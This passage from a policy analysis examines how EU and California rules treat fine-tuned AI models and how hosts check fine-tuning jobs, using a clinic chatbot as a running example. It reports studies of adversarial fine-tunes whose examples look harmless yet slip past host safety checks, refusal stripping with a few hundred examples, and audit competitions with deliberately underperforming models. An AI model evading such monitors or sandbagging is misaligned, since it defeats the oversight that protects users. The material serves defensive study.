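The number of parameters is the same in the first and third lines, so it cancels out. For an ordinary fine-tune, the rule therefore depends on whether the firm trains on more than a third as many tokens as the lab did. Here, a third is 5 trillion tokens, or 50,000 times the firm's archive. Training on that many would take about 1.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.5 million, at the speed and price assumed earlier for Nvidia's chips. The cancellation is also why the Commission used a fraction instead of a fixed number. Training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated firms differently depending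 on the size of the model they chose.

A firm that starts from a raw base model and aligns it from scratch on 4 billion tokens of conversations uses about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is still 1/1,250 of the threshold, so a firm can do all of a model's alignment without being its provider.

Cursor may be a rare case of a firm that exceeds the compute threshold. If its employee's estimate that only a quarter of the work came from the Kimi base refers to compute, then Cursor used three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the threshold. It would then have a provider's duties in the EU if a coding model counts as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg report that the AI Office's preliminary approach treated models that can only code as too narrow. They disagree, because a model that can write code for banks, hospitals and weapons isn't narrow in any useful sense. Cursor's model also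 responds to users in ordinary language, which makes it harder to call narrow.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking" and says it may change its approach. Reinforcement learning may bring more firms above the threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that all the training after pretraining may have used 40% of the compute for OpenAI's o1. A downstream firm that did the same amount of training on a model that had only been pretrained would use two thirds as much compute as the original developer had, which is twice the threshold.

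Firms that do cross the threshold may face a timing problem, according to Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), compliance professionals who advise or run such businesses. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* points out that a firm may have to document its changes to an older model straight away, while the lab that made the original has until August 2027 to document anything.

### When the lab has excluded the EU

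A firm can become a model's provider without changing any of its weights. Suppose a lab in California supplies its model only to American customers, and one of them builds the model into a product that it sells in Lyon. The Commission then regards the model as being on the EU market. The lab is normally still the model's provider, even if it never meant to do business in Europe.

The lab can avoid the provider's duties by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its use inside other companies' systems for the EU market. If a customer sells a product containing the model in the EU anyway, the customer becomes the model's provider.

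That could be a worse position than crossing the one-third line. The limit on a modifier's duties comes from a recital about modification and fine-tuning, and a firm in this position may have modified nothing. It would presumably have to document the whole model, including pretraining that it didn't carry out and can't inspect. If the model has systemic risk, the firm would also have the Article 55 duties. A small company would find these duties close to impossible to meet, which is a good reason to read the licence before choosing a model.

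### Becoming the provider of a high-risk product

Article 25 applies to high-risk AI systems, regardless of compute. Suppose the clinic firm's product is a high-risk medical device and a hospital chain buys it. If the chain puts its own name on the product, it becomes the provider, unless a contract allocates the duties differently. Retraining the product on its own patients' messages may be a substantial modification, which would also make the chain the provider. The chain can also become a provider by changing a product's purpose. For example, it might buy a program that only books appointments, which isn't high-risk, and use it to tell patients which painkillers they can take.

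A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that was assessed. A hospital can therefore retrain the clinic firm's product on its own messages without becoming a provider, as long as the firm planned for this in the first assessment and tested what happens. If the firm assessed only the version it shipped, a hospital that retrains it risks becoming a provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, describes what to cover in the first assessment as a strategic choice for the original provider, because it determines who has to do the reassessment later.

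The idea of foreseeing changes suits ordinary machinery better than neural networks. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025) that they knew of no technique that would let a provider calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

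CERRE also gives an example in which the risk changes without anyone making a substantial modification. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery. It feeds the score into a second system that suggests doses of anaesthetic and a third that raises the alarm if a patient deteriorates on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it with newer data, as planned in its assessment, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were tested with the old scores, so the ward system may now miss patients it used to catch.

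When someone substantially modifies a system, it counts as a new product and needs a new conformity assessment. EU guidance on product rules lets the new provider skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. The original provider has to cooperate by supplying information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. However, CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change.

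Experts disagree most about changes of purpose. Hacker and Holweg hold that if an HR department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job candidates, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. CERRE agrees about a tool built to rank applicants. It is less sure about an office assistant that HR staff happen to use to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn very many ordinary users into providers.

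The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification would put some of this burden back on the maker. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Makers of general tools therefore have a strong reason to exclude those uses. Two companies in Endal and colleagues' case studies did so. One sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4, and the other, the Swiss firm Unique AI, sells AI agents to banks and insurers.

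Hacker and Holweg would extend the branding rule to models by analogy, so that a company offering a barely changed GPT-4 as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become a model provider. They think a company using an invented name like "UnicornGPT" would not, which makes the proposal easy to get around. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that a modifier must make a significant change to the model to become a provider. The chatbot company in Endal and colleagues' study worried that selling its service under its own brand made it a model provider, but concluded that it didn't.

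Mayer Brown notes that when the high-risk rules start, they will apply to systems already in service only if those systems' designs later change significantly. If the clinic firm starts selling its product before August 2028, it could stay outside the high-risk rules for years by avoiding significant design changes. This is an unfortunate incentive because the product may need retraining to fix its advice about blood thinners.

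### How small changes escape a compute threshold

The Commission is surely right to expect that a firm using a third of the model's original training compute will change the model significantly. But the rule is only useful if firms using much less compute generally don't make significant changes, and experiments show that they can.

After Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, it gave misaligned answers to about half their questions about gender equality. Meta had trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. If each example was 300 tokens long, one pass over the data used about 17 million times less compute than the one-third threshold. Compressing Perplexity's adapted model to 8 bits, which took no training compute, made it refuse topics again.

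Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that compute is a poor guide here because it is much harder to add skills or knowledge to a model than to remove them. A compute threshold reasonably measures how much a firm could have added, but the usual worry about fine-tuning is that it removes something, such as a refusal or a warning about bleeding. Hacker and Holweg call the assumption that a small dataset means a small change "technically incorrect".

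The Commission defends the rule on the grounds that it gives firms certainty and lets the vast majority build on existing models without what it calls excessive regulatory burden. A firm can calculate whether it will cross the threshold before it starts training. Endal and colleagues are less convinced about the certainty, since labs don't always publish the figures needed for that calculation. But most firms are so far below the threshold that a rough estimate is enough.

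A better defence of the rule, at least for ordinary models, is that a lower threshold would mostly produce more documents. If the clinic firm did become a model provider, it would still not have to test the model's answers about warfarin. The rules that could protect the patient are those for high-risk systems, which apply to the firm's product however little compute it used.

This defence doesn't work for models with systemic risk, where providers do have to test the model and reduce the danger. Suppose someone downloads a very capable open model, strips out its refusals with a few hundred examples and publishes the result. Hacker and Holweg use the similar case of a chatbot tuned on hate speech. If only the original lab can be a provider, the person who made the dangerous version has no duty under Article 55, and the lab didn't make that version. The Commission could still argue that the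 change in systemic risk was significant and treat the one-third threshold as indicative, though its FAQ would make that argument awkward.

### Measuring the behaviour instead

One alternative is to compare the original and fine-tuned models directly. The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts to work out how. In the resulting framework, which does not represent the Commission's position, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two kinds of comparison.

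The first gives each model a score for several broad abilities and adds up the differences. If the original scores sᵢ on ability i and the modified model scores s′ᵢ, the distance between them is

d = Σ |sᵢ − s′ᵢ|

Under this measure, successive changes add up if they affect different abilities or push the same ability in the same direction, so a regulator could use it to follow a model through a series of small modifications.

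The second compares the models' answers question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a published measure called CAPA, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a patient needs a warning, the original model gets 90 right, and the fine-tuned model gets 60 of those 90 right and no others. They agree on 70 questions, the 60 that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%, so κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42 ≈ 0.29. A κ of 1 would mean that they always gave the same answer.

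Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing broad abilities, because a general-purpose model is by definition one that can do many things. This looks like the wrong choice for detecting the problems that fine-tuning causes. Bakman and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored close to the originals on general tests, so profiles of their broad abilities would probably have been nearly identical. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention adding a model's tendencies to the profile but leave that for future work. Comparing individual answers would reveal the missing warnings, but only if someone thought to include questions about warfarin.

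The framework also proposes a way to reduce testing. For each common method of changing a model, researchers would vary inputs such as compute and data, measure how far the model's behaviour moved, and check whether the inputs predict the change. If they did, a firm could use the prediction instead of testing. Such a study might support a compute rule for some methods but not for others. The framework sets no threshold for either comparison. It treats that as a policy decision and takes the view that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

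### Asking what could go wrong

Hacker and Holweg keep the one-third compute threshold and add a "consequence scan", which the firm would carry out itself. The scan is based on an engineering method that lists the ways a product can fail and rates how severe, how likely and how hard to detect each failure is. They chose it over requiring every firm to prove by testing that its fine-tune hadn't changed the risks, which they considered too burdensome for small companies. A firm would become a provider if it passed the compute threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk from the modification. Only a change in systemic risk would trigger the Article 55 duties.

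In their examples, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would not normally make a firm a provider. The developer of a chatbot would become one if the trainers overlooked psychological warning signs and the chatbot then sometimes gave suicidal users harmful advice. The clinic firm's case is closer to the chatbot. An honest scan would include the possibility that correct old replies teach the model to leave out warnings, so the firm would probably become a model provider and, in Hacker and Holweg's view, a "manufacturer" in product-liability law as well.

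The test targets the right thing, but the firm carries out its own scan and has much to gain from finding nothing. "Major risk" is also vague enough that two careful lawyers could disagree about most medical products. Hacker and Holweg were responding to the draft guidelines, and the Commission kept the compute rule without their addition. A firm can still do the scan voluntarily. It would take the clinic firm a few days and help it find the questions that need extra training examples.

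CERRE's June 2026 proposals deal mainly with high-risk products. CERRE wants the AI Office to publish criteria for a substantial modification, such as new functions that add risk or a marked change in accuracy, bias or robustness. It also wants lists of changes that do and don't count, similar to the existing EU guidance on medical software. Fine-tuning on different data is one of the changes it says could matter. Others are new tools, rewritten system prompts, adjusted filters and weaker human supervision, which a compute threshold would not detect.

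CERRE would leave routine updates outside the rules so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. To prevent abuse, it suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Such a check would suit the clinic firm, which might retrain every month on new messages without ever making a change that looked important by itself. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE says its authors work independently. Such companies would want routine updates exempted, but patients also benefit if a firm can fix a bad answer quickly.

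### California's thresholds

California's legislators answered the same question with fixed compute thresholds in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

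For a model at the 10²⁶ line, California's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have been 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's one third. But California's threshold would have stayed fixed, while the Commission's rises with the compute used to train the original model. If that model had been trained with 10²⁷ operations, a firm fine-tuning it would have become a developer in California at 3% of the original compute, compared with the EU's threshold of 33%.

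SB 1047 also treated firms below the threshold differently. It classed a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer's duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm extended to derivatives. If a customer had removed the refusals with a few hundred examples, the lab's compliance would have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care to prevent that. This would have closed the gap in Hacker and Holweg's example, but it would also have made labs answer for the actions of people they may never have heard of. That was one of the main objections to the bill from supporters of open models.

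SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. On the most natural reading, the law doesn't cover a firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model unless the firm uses about 10²⁶ operations of its own, though the wording isn't perfectly clear.

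| Rule | Compute at which a firm that fine-tunes becomes responsible for a model | How many times larger than the clinic firm's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | A third of the original: here 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 |
| EU fallback, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10²² | 800 |
| EU fallback, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79,000 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵, and more than $10 million | 710,000 |
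| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, on the most natural reading | 2.4 million |

The clinic firm's model is too small to fall under either SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, or the Californian law he signed a year later. He objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. A product that advises patients on blood thinners is a fair example of what he described.

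## Checks when fine-tuning runs on the upstream provider's servers

A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own servers can read the customer's data, test the finished model and refuse to release it. It can do this even when the changes are too small to fall under the EU's one-third rule on compute. OpenAI and Microsoft both run such checks, using fixed lists of harmful content. A determined customer can still hide harmful training from these checks, and a model can pass them but give bad advice even if the customer is honest.

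### Who still offers it

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is closed to new customers, so the clinic firm could not use it. According to OpenAI, since 2 July 2026 only organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can start a training job, and they will lose that right on 6 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January, along with every fine-tuned version of them, so a customer who trains one on the last possible day can use it for little more than a week.

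Google is instead expanding its fine-tuning service. It made fine-tuning of its Gemini 3 models generally available on 19 October 2026 and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Microsoft and Amazon also sell fine-tuning, including for other companies' models. The table combines these announcements with Microsoft's retirement schedule from June 2026 and two Amazon manuals, *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. It leaves out image models.

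| Host | Models | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Recent users of fine-tuned models, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 (reinforcement fine-tuning) | Approved customers |
| Microsoft | Open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral-3B | Foundry customers |
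| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon | Nova models, Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Claude 3 Haiku | AWS customers |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B (reinforcement fine-tuning) | AWS customers |

Small models are popular with customers who need speed. Microsoft reports that CoStar Group fine-tuned Ministral-3B for the search function on its property site Homes.com. But providers offer fine-tuning for few of the newest large models. The only Claude model on Amazon's list dates from March 2024, and Google has not announced fine-tuning for Gemini 4 in its release notes. A firm that wants to adapt a model close to the frontier often has to download open weights, and then no host checks the result.

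The clinic firm can still get Llama 3.3 70B from Microsoft or Amazon.

### From upload to release

The firm first uploads its training file, which Microsoft scans for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the scan finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and the firm isn't charged and gets a message naming the categories. OpenAI screens files too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer posted a notice saying that their file was rejected because too many examples violated OpenAI's usage policies.

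A filter like this could flag good replies in a clinic's archive, because patients write about overdoses, injuries and sexual health, and a good reply has to discuss these subjects plainly. But the old replies approving ibuprofen would pass easily, because nothing in them looks harmful.

During training, a provider could add defences such as the drift penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested, but neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's guide describes doing so. Microsoft says a customer who pauses a job can use the partly trained model only if it has passed the safety evaluation. Without this rule, a customer could avoid the final evaluation by never finishing the training.

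When training ends, OpenAI tests the model in the 13 categories listed in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content, instructions for illegal acts, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. If the model gives more bad answers in any category than that category's threshold allows, OpenAI blocks it from use and tells the customer which category it failed, so the customer can improve the data and try again.

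Microsoft simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model, using the same method as for the original models, and measures the four kinds of harm it looked for in the data. It then records only whether the model is "deployable". Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters. They don't pay for training a model that fails. The guide describes these checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so the clinic firm shouldn't assume that a fine-tuned Llama goes through them.

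The two companies' tests differ enough that a customer could pass one and fail the other with the same data. Neither guide gives the thresholds or the number of test questions, so a customer who passes can't tell by how much. Google may not have an equivalent. As of December 2025, Google Cloud's tuning guide described optional evaluations that the customer sets up, but no safety test that a model must pass.

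After release, the host can monitor every request. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. To avoid this, a firm can attach a scrambled identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole firm. Google Cloud made similar identifiers generally available on 11 November 2026.

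OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and it cannot reverse a block on an individual identifier. Blocking the wrong patient in a clinic's product would be a serious problem. The rules describe requests to GPT-5, which OpenAI doesn't offer for fine-tuning on its own platform, so it is unclear how much of this monitoring covers a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

### An agent that inspects the whole job

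Standard tests can miss a model that behaves badly only when someone phrases a request in a particular way. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a more flexible check. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on eight datasets designed to make the models harmful. Each training example looked harmless by itself, and all eight jobs got past OpenAI's existing defences. For comparison, they made five harmless fine-tunes, including one on Alpaca, one on questions about proteins and disease, and one in Kashmiri.

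Their auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent. It could read the training examples, get a summary of the whole file, and ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question. It could also run the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, and rewrite them to match any pattern it noticed in the data. After about 20 steps, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The host chooses the score at which it flags a job.

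Egler and colleagues ran more than 1,400 audits with different sets of tools. With each set, the agent audited every fine-tune 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The table gives the detection rate when the agent wrongly flagged harmless jobs in 1% of their audits.

| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs detected |
|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 19.4% |
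| Training data only | 23.1% |
| Training data and both models | 20.3% |
| Training data, both models and adapted requests | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the file and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The standard requests, the closest thing here to the hosts' own tests, caught only a fifth of the harmful jobs. Detection improved greatly when the agent could use what it read in the data to decide how to question the model. OpenAI and Microsoft already have everything needed for such an audit.

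The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because its 1% false-alarm rate rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits, which covered just five models. When Egler and colleagues raised the detection threshold enough to remove that false alarm, the full set of tools detected only 6.2% of the harmful jobs. Pooling audits helped more than adding tools. A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits, using only the data and the two models, detected 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

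Some of the "false" alarms were also justified. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues found, and the Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues counted these jobs as harmless because nobody intended harm. That is the right way to count if the aim is to catch attackers, but a host that wanted to warn honest customers about accidental damage would count such an alarm as a success. An alarm doesn't always mean that the fine-tuning did the damage, though, because an agent that tries hard enough can make almost any model misbehave.

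Claude Sonnet 4 is old by the standards of December 2026, and a current model would probably detect more, though its safeguards might make it refuse some of the work. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over Opus 4, which has stronger safeguards, because Opus 4 refused to work with some of the material. They also tried and failed to distract their auditor with misleading training data, but they think a skilled attacker might succeed.

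### What a 1% false-alarm rate means in practice

Most fine-tuning customers are honest, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If p is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged jobs that are really harmful is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one job in 1,000 is harmful, and a host audits 100,000 jobs at the rates Egler and colleagues measured:

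- Harmful jobs: 100, of which the agent flags about 56
- Harmless jobs: 99,900, of which it flags 999
- Flagged jobs that are really harmful: 56 ÷ 1,055 ≈ 5.3%

About 19 of every 20 flagged customers would have done nothing wrong, and 44 harmful jobs would get through. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the assumption that one job in 1,000 is harmful. If one in 100 were harmful, 36% of the flags would be right.

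The share of flagged jobs that are harmful depends just as heavily on the false-alarm rate. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and at that rate only 1.1% of flagged jobs would be harmful. If one job in 1,000 is harmful, the agent could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,800 harmless jobs for half its flags to be right. Showing that it met this standard would take roughly 5,300 audits of harmless jobs without a false alarm, by the rule of thumb used earlier for the clinic firm's tests (n ≈ 3/p).

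A host that automatically blocked every flagged job would therefore treat many customers unfairly. But the audit could still be very useful for choosing which jobs to review. A reviewer who checked the 1,055 flagged jobs, about 1% of the total, would find more than half of all the harmful ones. In the clinic firm's case, that reviewer might be reading patients' messages.

### Forecasting the damage before training

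An audit happens after the host has trained the model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked whether the training data alone could reveal the problem. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each of its more than 5,000 questions is about the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode significantly more common.

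Chen and colleagues found the right answers by fine-tuning the models and then giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic option calls this an excellent strategy. An increase in a failure mode counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

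Ten of the datasets contained a deliberate flaw. Six, including one about health, contained harmless questions and answers. The other 16 came from two real training collections and were either clean or had 10%, 25% or 50% bad examples. Chen and colleagues held back the five most capable models and some datasets, then used them to test the forecasts.

They scored the forecasts in three ways. One is the share of correct answers on a test set split evenly between cases where the failure increased and cases where it didn't. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the failure increased as riskier than one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error,

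(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast and yᵢ is 1 if the failure increased and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best leading model without extra help | 0.653 | |
| Open model trained on earlier results | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the four signals described below | 0.785 | 0.206 |
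| Chen and colleagues' own system | 0.801 | 0.134 |

When Chen and colleagues simply asked leading models for a forecast, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, no better than chance on the evenly split test set.

Chen and colleagues' system got 69.7% right. It gives a simple statistical model four numbers:

- how often the failure mode appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
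- how coherently the data pushes towards that failure
- how strongly the data pushes towards its worst failure of any kind
- how often the model already failed before fine-tuning

An AI agent reads the dataset to produce the second and third numbers. The system relies almost entirely on the third, so in effect it rates how corrupt the data looks overall. This works because dataset choice explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model or failure mode did.

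The improvement is fairly modest. Failures increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who knew this and answered 22% every time would have a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172. Chen and colleagues' 0.134 is about a fifth better. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.206 is worse than always answering 22%, even though the model ranked the cases well. A host couldn't use forecasts of this quality to reject jobs automatically, because if the system is equally accurate on harmful and harmless jobs, it would wrongly reject about 30% of the harmless ones.

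A more promising use is to find examples to remove. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, and removed the ones their system flagged as risky. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models they tested were less misaligned after training on the filtered data than after training on the full data. But the results were mixed when they compared filtering with removing the same number of conversations at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with filtering and by 0.13 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

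The forecasts would probably fail on the clinic firm's main problem. The firm's archive could consist entirely of correct replies, so the agent would find no corruption, but Bakman and colleagues showed that correct examples can still teach a model to give bad advice in another setting. The benchmark also excludes damage no larger than a model's usual drift after harmless training, which may be most of the damage a well-meaning firm causes. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time. The forecaster also has to know which failure to look for.

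### What honest customers lose

The simpler checks already reject some files wrongly. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had run the training file through OpenAI's own moderation model at a very strict setting, which flagged nothing. OpenAI accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but rejected it for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. The rejection notice didn't identify the offending examples, so the customer had no obvious way to fix them.

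In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model they had fine-tuned to plan data analysis failed OpenAI's tests. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed, using the same settings and random seed, and that model failed too. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem from recurring. Forum posts give only the customer's side and can't show how common such cases are, but they show that a dataset that passes once can fail later.

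Chance alone can change a result when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the host blocks a model that gives more than ten bad answers. A model that answers badly 4% of the time will average eight. The number will vary from one run to the next, and by the binomial formula the model will fail about 18% of the time. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI doesn't publish its own.)

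If the clinic firm retrains its product because it was giving dangerous advice about blood thinners, a check that wrongly rejects the new version could do real harm by delaying the fix. The firm should keep the previous version available, along with a filter for questions about the affected drugs.

The host can also retire the model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI withdrew it. Most of it would be, because the customer never gets the weights. OpenAI's notice for GPT-4.1 is dated 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown instead of the six it normally promises. Microsoft's schedule lets fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 run on Azure until October 2027. After that, the firm that fine-tuned the model would have to train and test a replacement.

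Customers also give up some privacy. The clinic firm has to send its patients' messages to the host before any check can start. Microsoft limits the exposure by running its evaluations in private workspaces in the same geographical area as the customer's service, and by not storing training data for the evaluations. Under Google Cloud's December 2025 guide, the computation could move to other US or EU regions without the customer noticing. An auditing agent would need more access than a simple filter, because it has to read the data closely to work out what to ask the model.

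However well a host runs its checks, they mostly cover its own list of harms. None of Microsoft's four categories or OpenAI's 13 covers whether a model warns people taking warfarin about ibuprofen. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, but the tool it built for this was due to shut down on 30 November 2026, and it now directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

OpenAI also suggests setting aside part of the training data as a test. This works well for measuring whether the model has learned the firm's style, but it could miss the clinic firm's worst problem. The test would contain the same kind of past replies, in which a clinician who had the chart open correctly approved ibuprofen, so a model that had learned to approve it for everyone would score well. The firm needs new questions in which the right answer depends on the patient's other medicines.

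## Checks after the weights have left the upstream provider

If the clinic firm downloads the 70-billion-parameter model instead of fine-tuning it on someone else's servers, the lab no longer sees the training data, the finished model or the patients' questions. It may not even know the firm exists. The lab can still send questions to the product, as any customer can, but some tests also need the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. Others need the adapted weights, which few firms will want to hand to a supplier that might also be a competitor.

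### What the firm's own tests can show

The easiest source of information is the firm. Hacker and Holweg propose that the lab and the firm share the testing. The lab tests the original model in general use with standard benchmarks, and publishes the results and any known risks. The firm tests the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. Someone then repeats the lab's tests on the adapted model and compares the results.

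This division is sensible because the lab knows little about clinics and the firm knows little about specialist work such as testing for cyberattack skills. But a test report proves only that the firm reported those results. The firm might have left out failures, or tested a different version from the one it sells, as Perplexity did with its 70-billion-parameter model. Including a hash, a short code computed from the weights file, would at least show which file the firm says it tested.

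The report also has to cover more than the model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a position paper from May, write the behaviour of a product as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is what the firm builds around them, such as instructions, search tools and the interface, and C is the setting, including the users and their supervisors. Their example is close to the clinic firm's. One medical product passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. Another, with identical weights, makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. No test of the weights alone can tell these two products apart.

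Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders rate 16 well-known benchmarks on eight features of real use. None scored whether a reply helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches its answer.

They then gave three models 15 questions on medicine, law and technology under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out something the model needed to know. The coders, who didn't know which instructions a model had received, rated how well each reply helped the user check it, from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the 12 incomplete questions under two of the four sets:

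| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| State uncertainty and assumptions, and offer ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The same instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum but had no effect on GPT-4o's. If the clinic firm relied on such instructions and then switched models, it could lose the safeguard even if the instructions stayed the same.

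With only twelve questions per cell, Llama's apparent decline could be due to chance. The coders rated only three of the eight features in these transcripts. They judged whether a reply offered ways to check it, not whether it was correct, and no real users took part. For GPT-4o and Llama, the instructions made no statistically significant difference to any of the three features, so a test of the model alone might have been a fair guide to those two, but finding that out required testing them with the instructions too. The paper shows that a good score for a model doesn't prove that a product is safe, but it doesn't measure how often such scores are misleading.

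Its most useful product for a lab may be a six-row form for reporting results. The rows cover the level the claim is about, the evidence on the model, the evidence on its conversations with users, the instructions and tools the tester used, the users and supervisors, and the combinations the claim covers. "Not measured" is an acceptable answer. The clinic firm would have to state on this form whether it tested the warfarin question with the patient's medication list in the prompt.

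### What an outside auditor can find

An independent auditor can examine weights and patient messages that the firm won't show the lab, if the firm agrees or its contract requires it. Audits of this kind have a mixed record. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of competitions. In one, teams had to discover 52 hidden biases in a model, and some failed even after tens of hours of work. In the other, auditors examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tests, and classified one of the five correctly.

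A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. But the organizers of these competitions hid the faults on purpose. The clinic firm has no reason to hide anything, and an auditor who could read its archive and knew to ask about drug interactions would have a much easier job.

### Comparing the adapted model with the original

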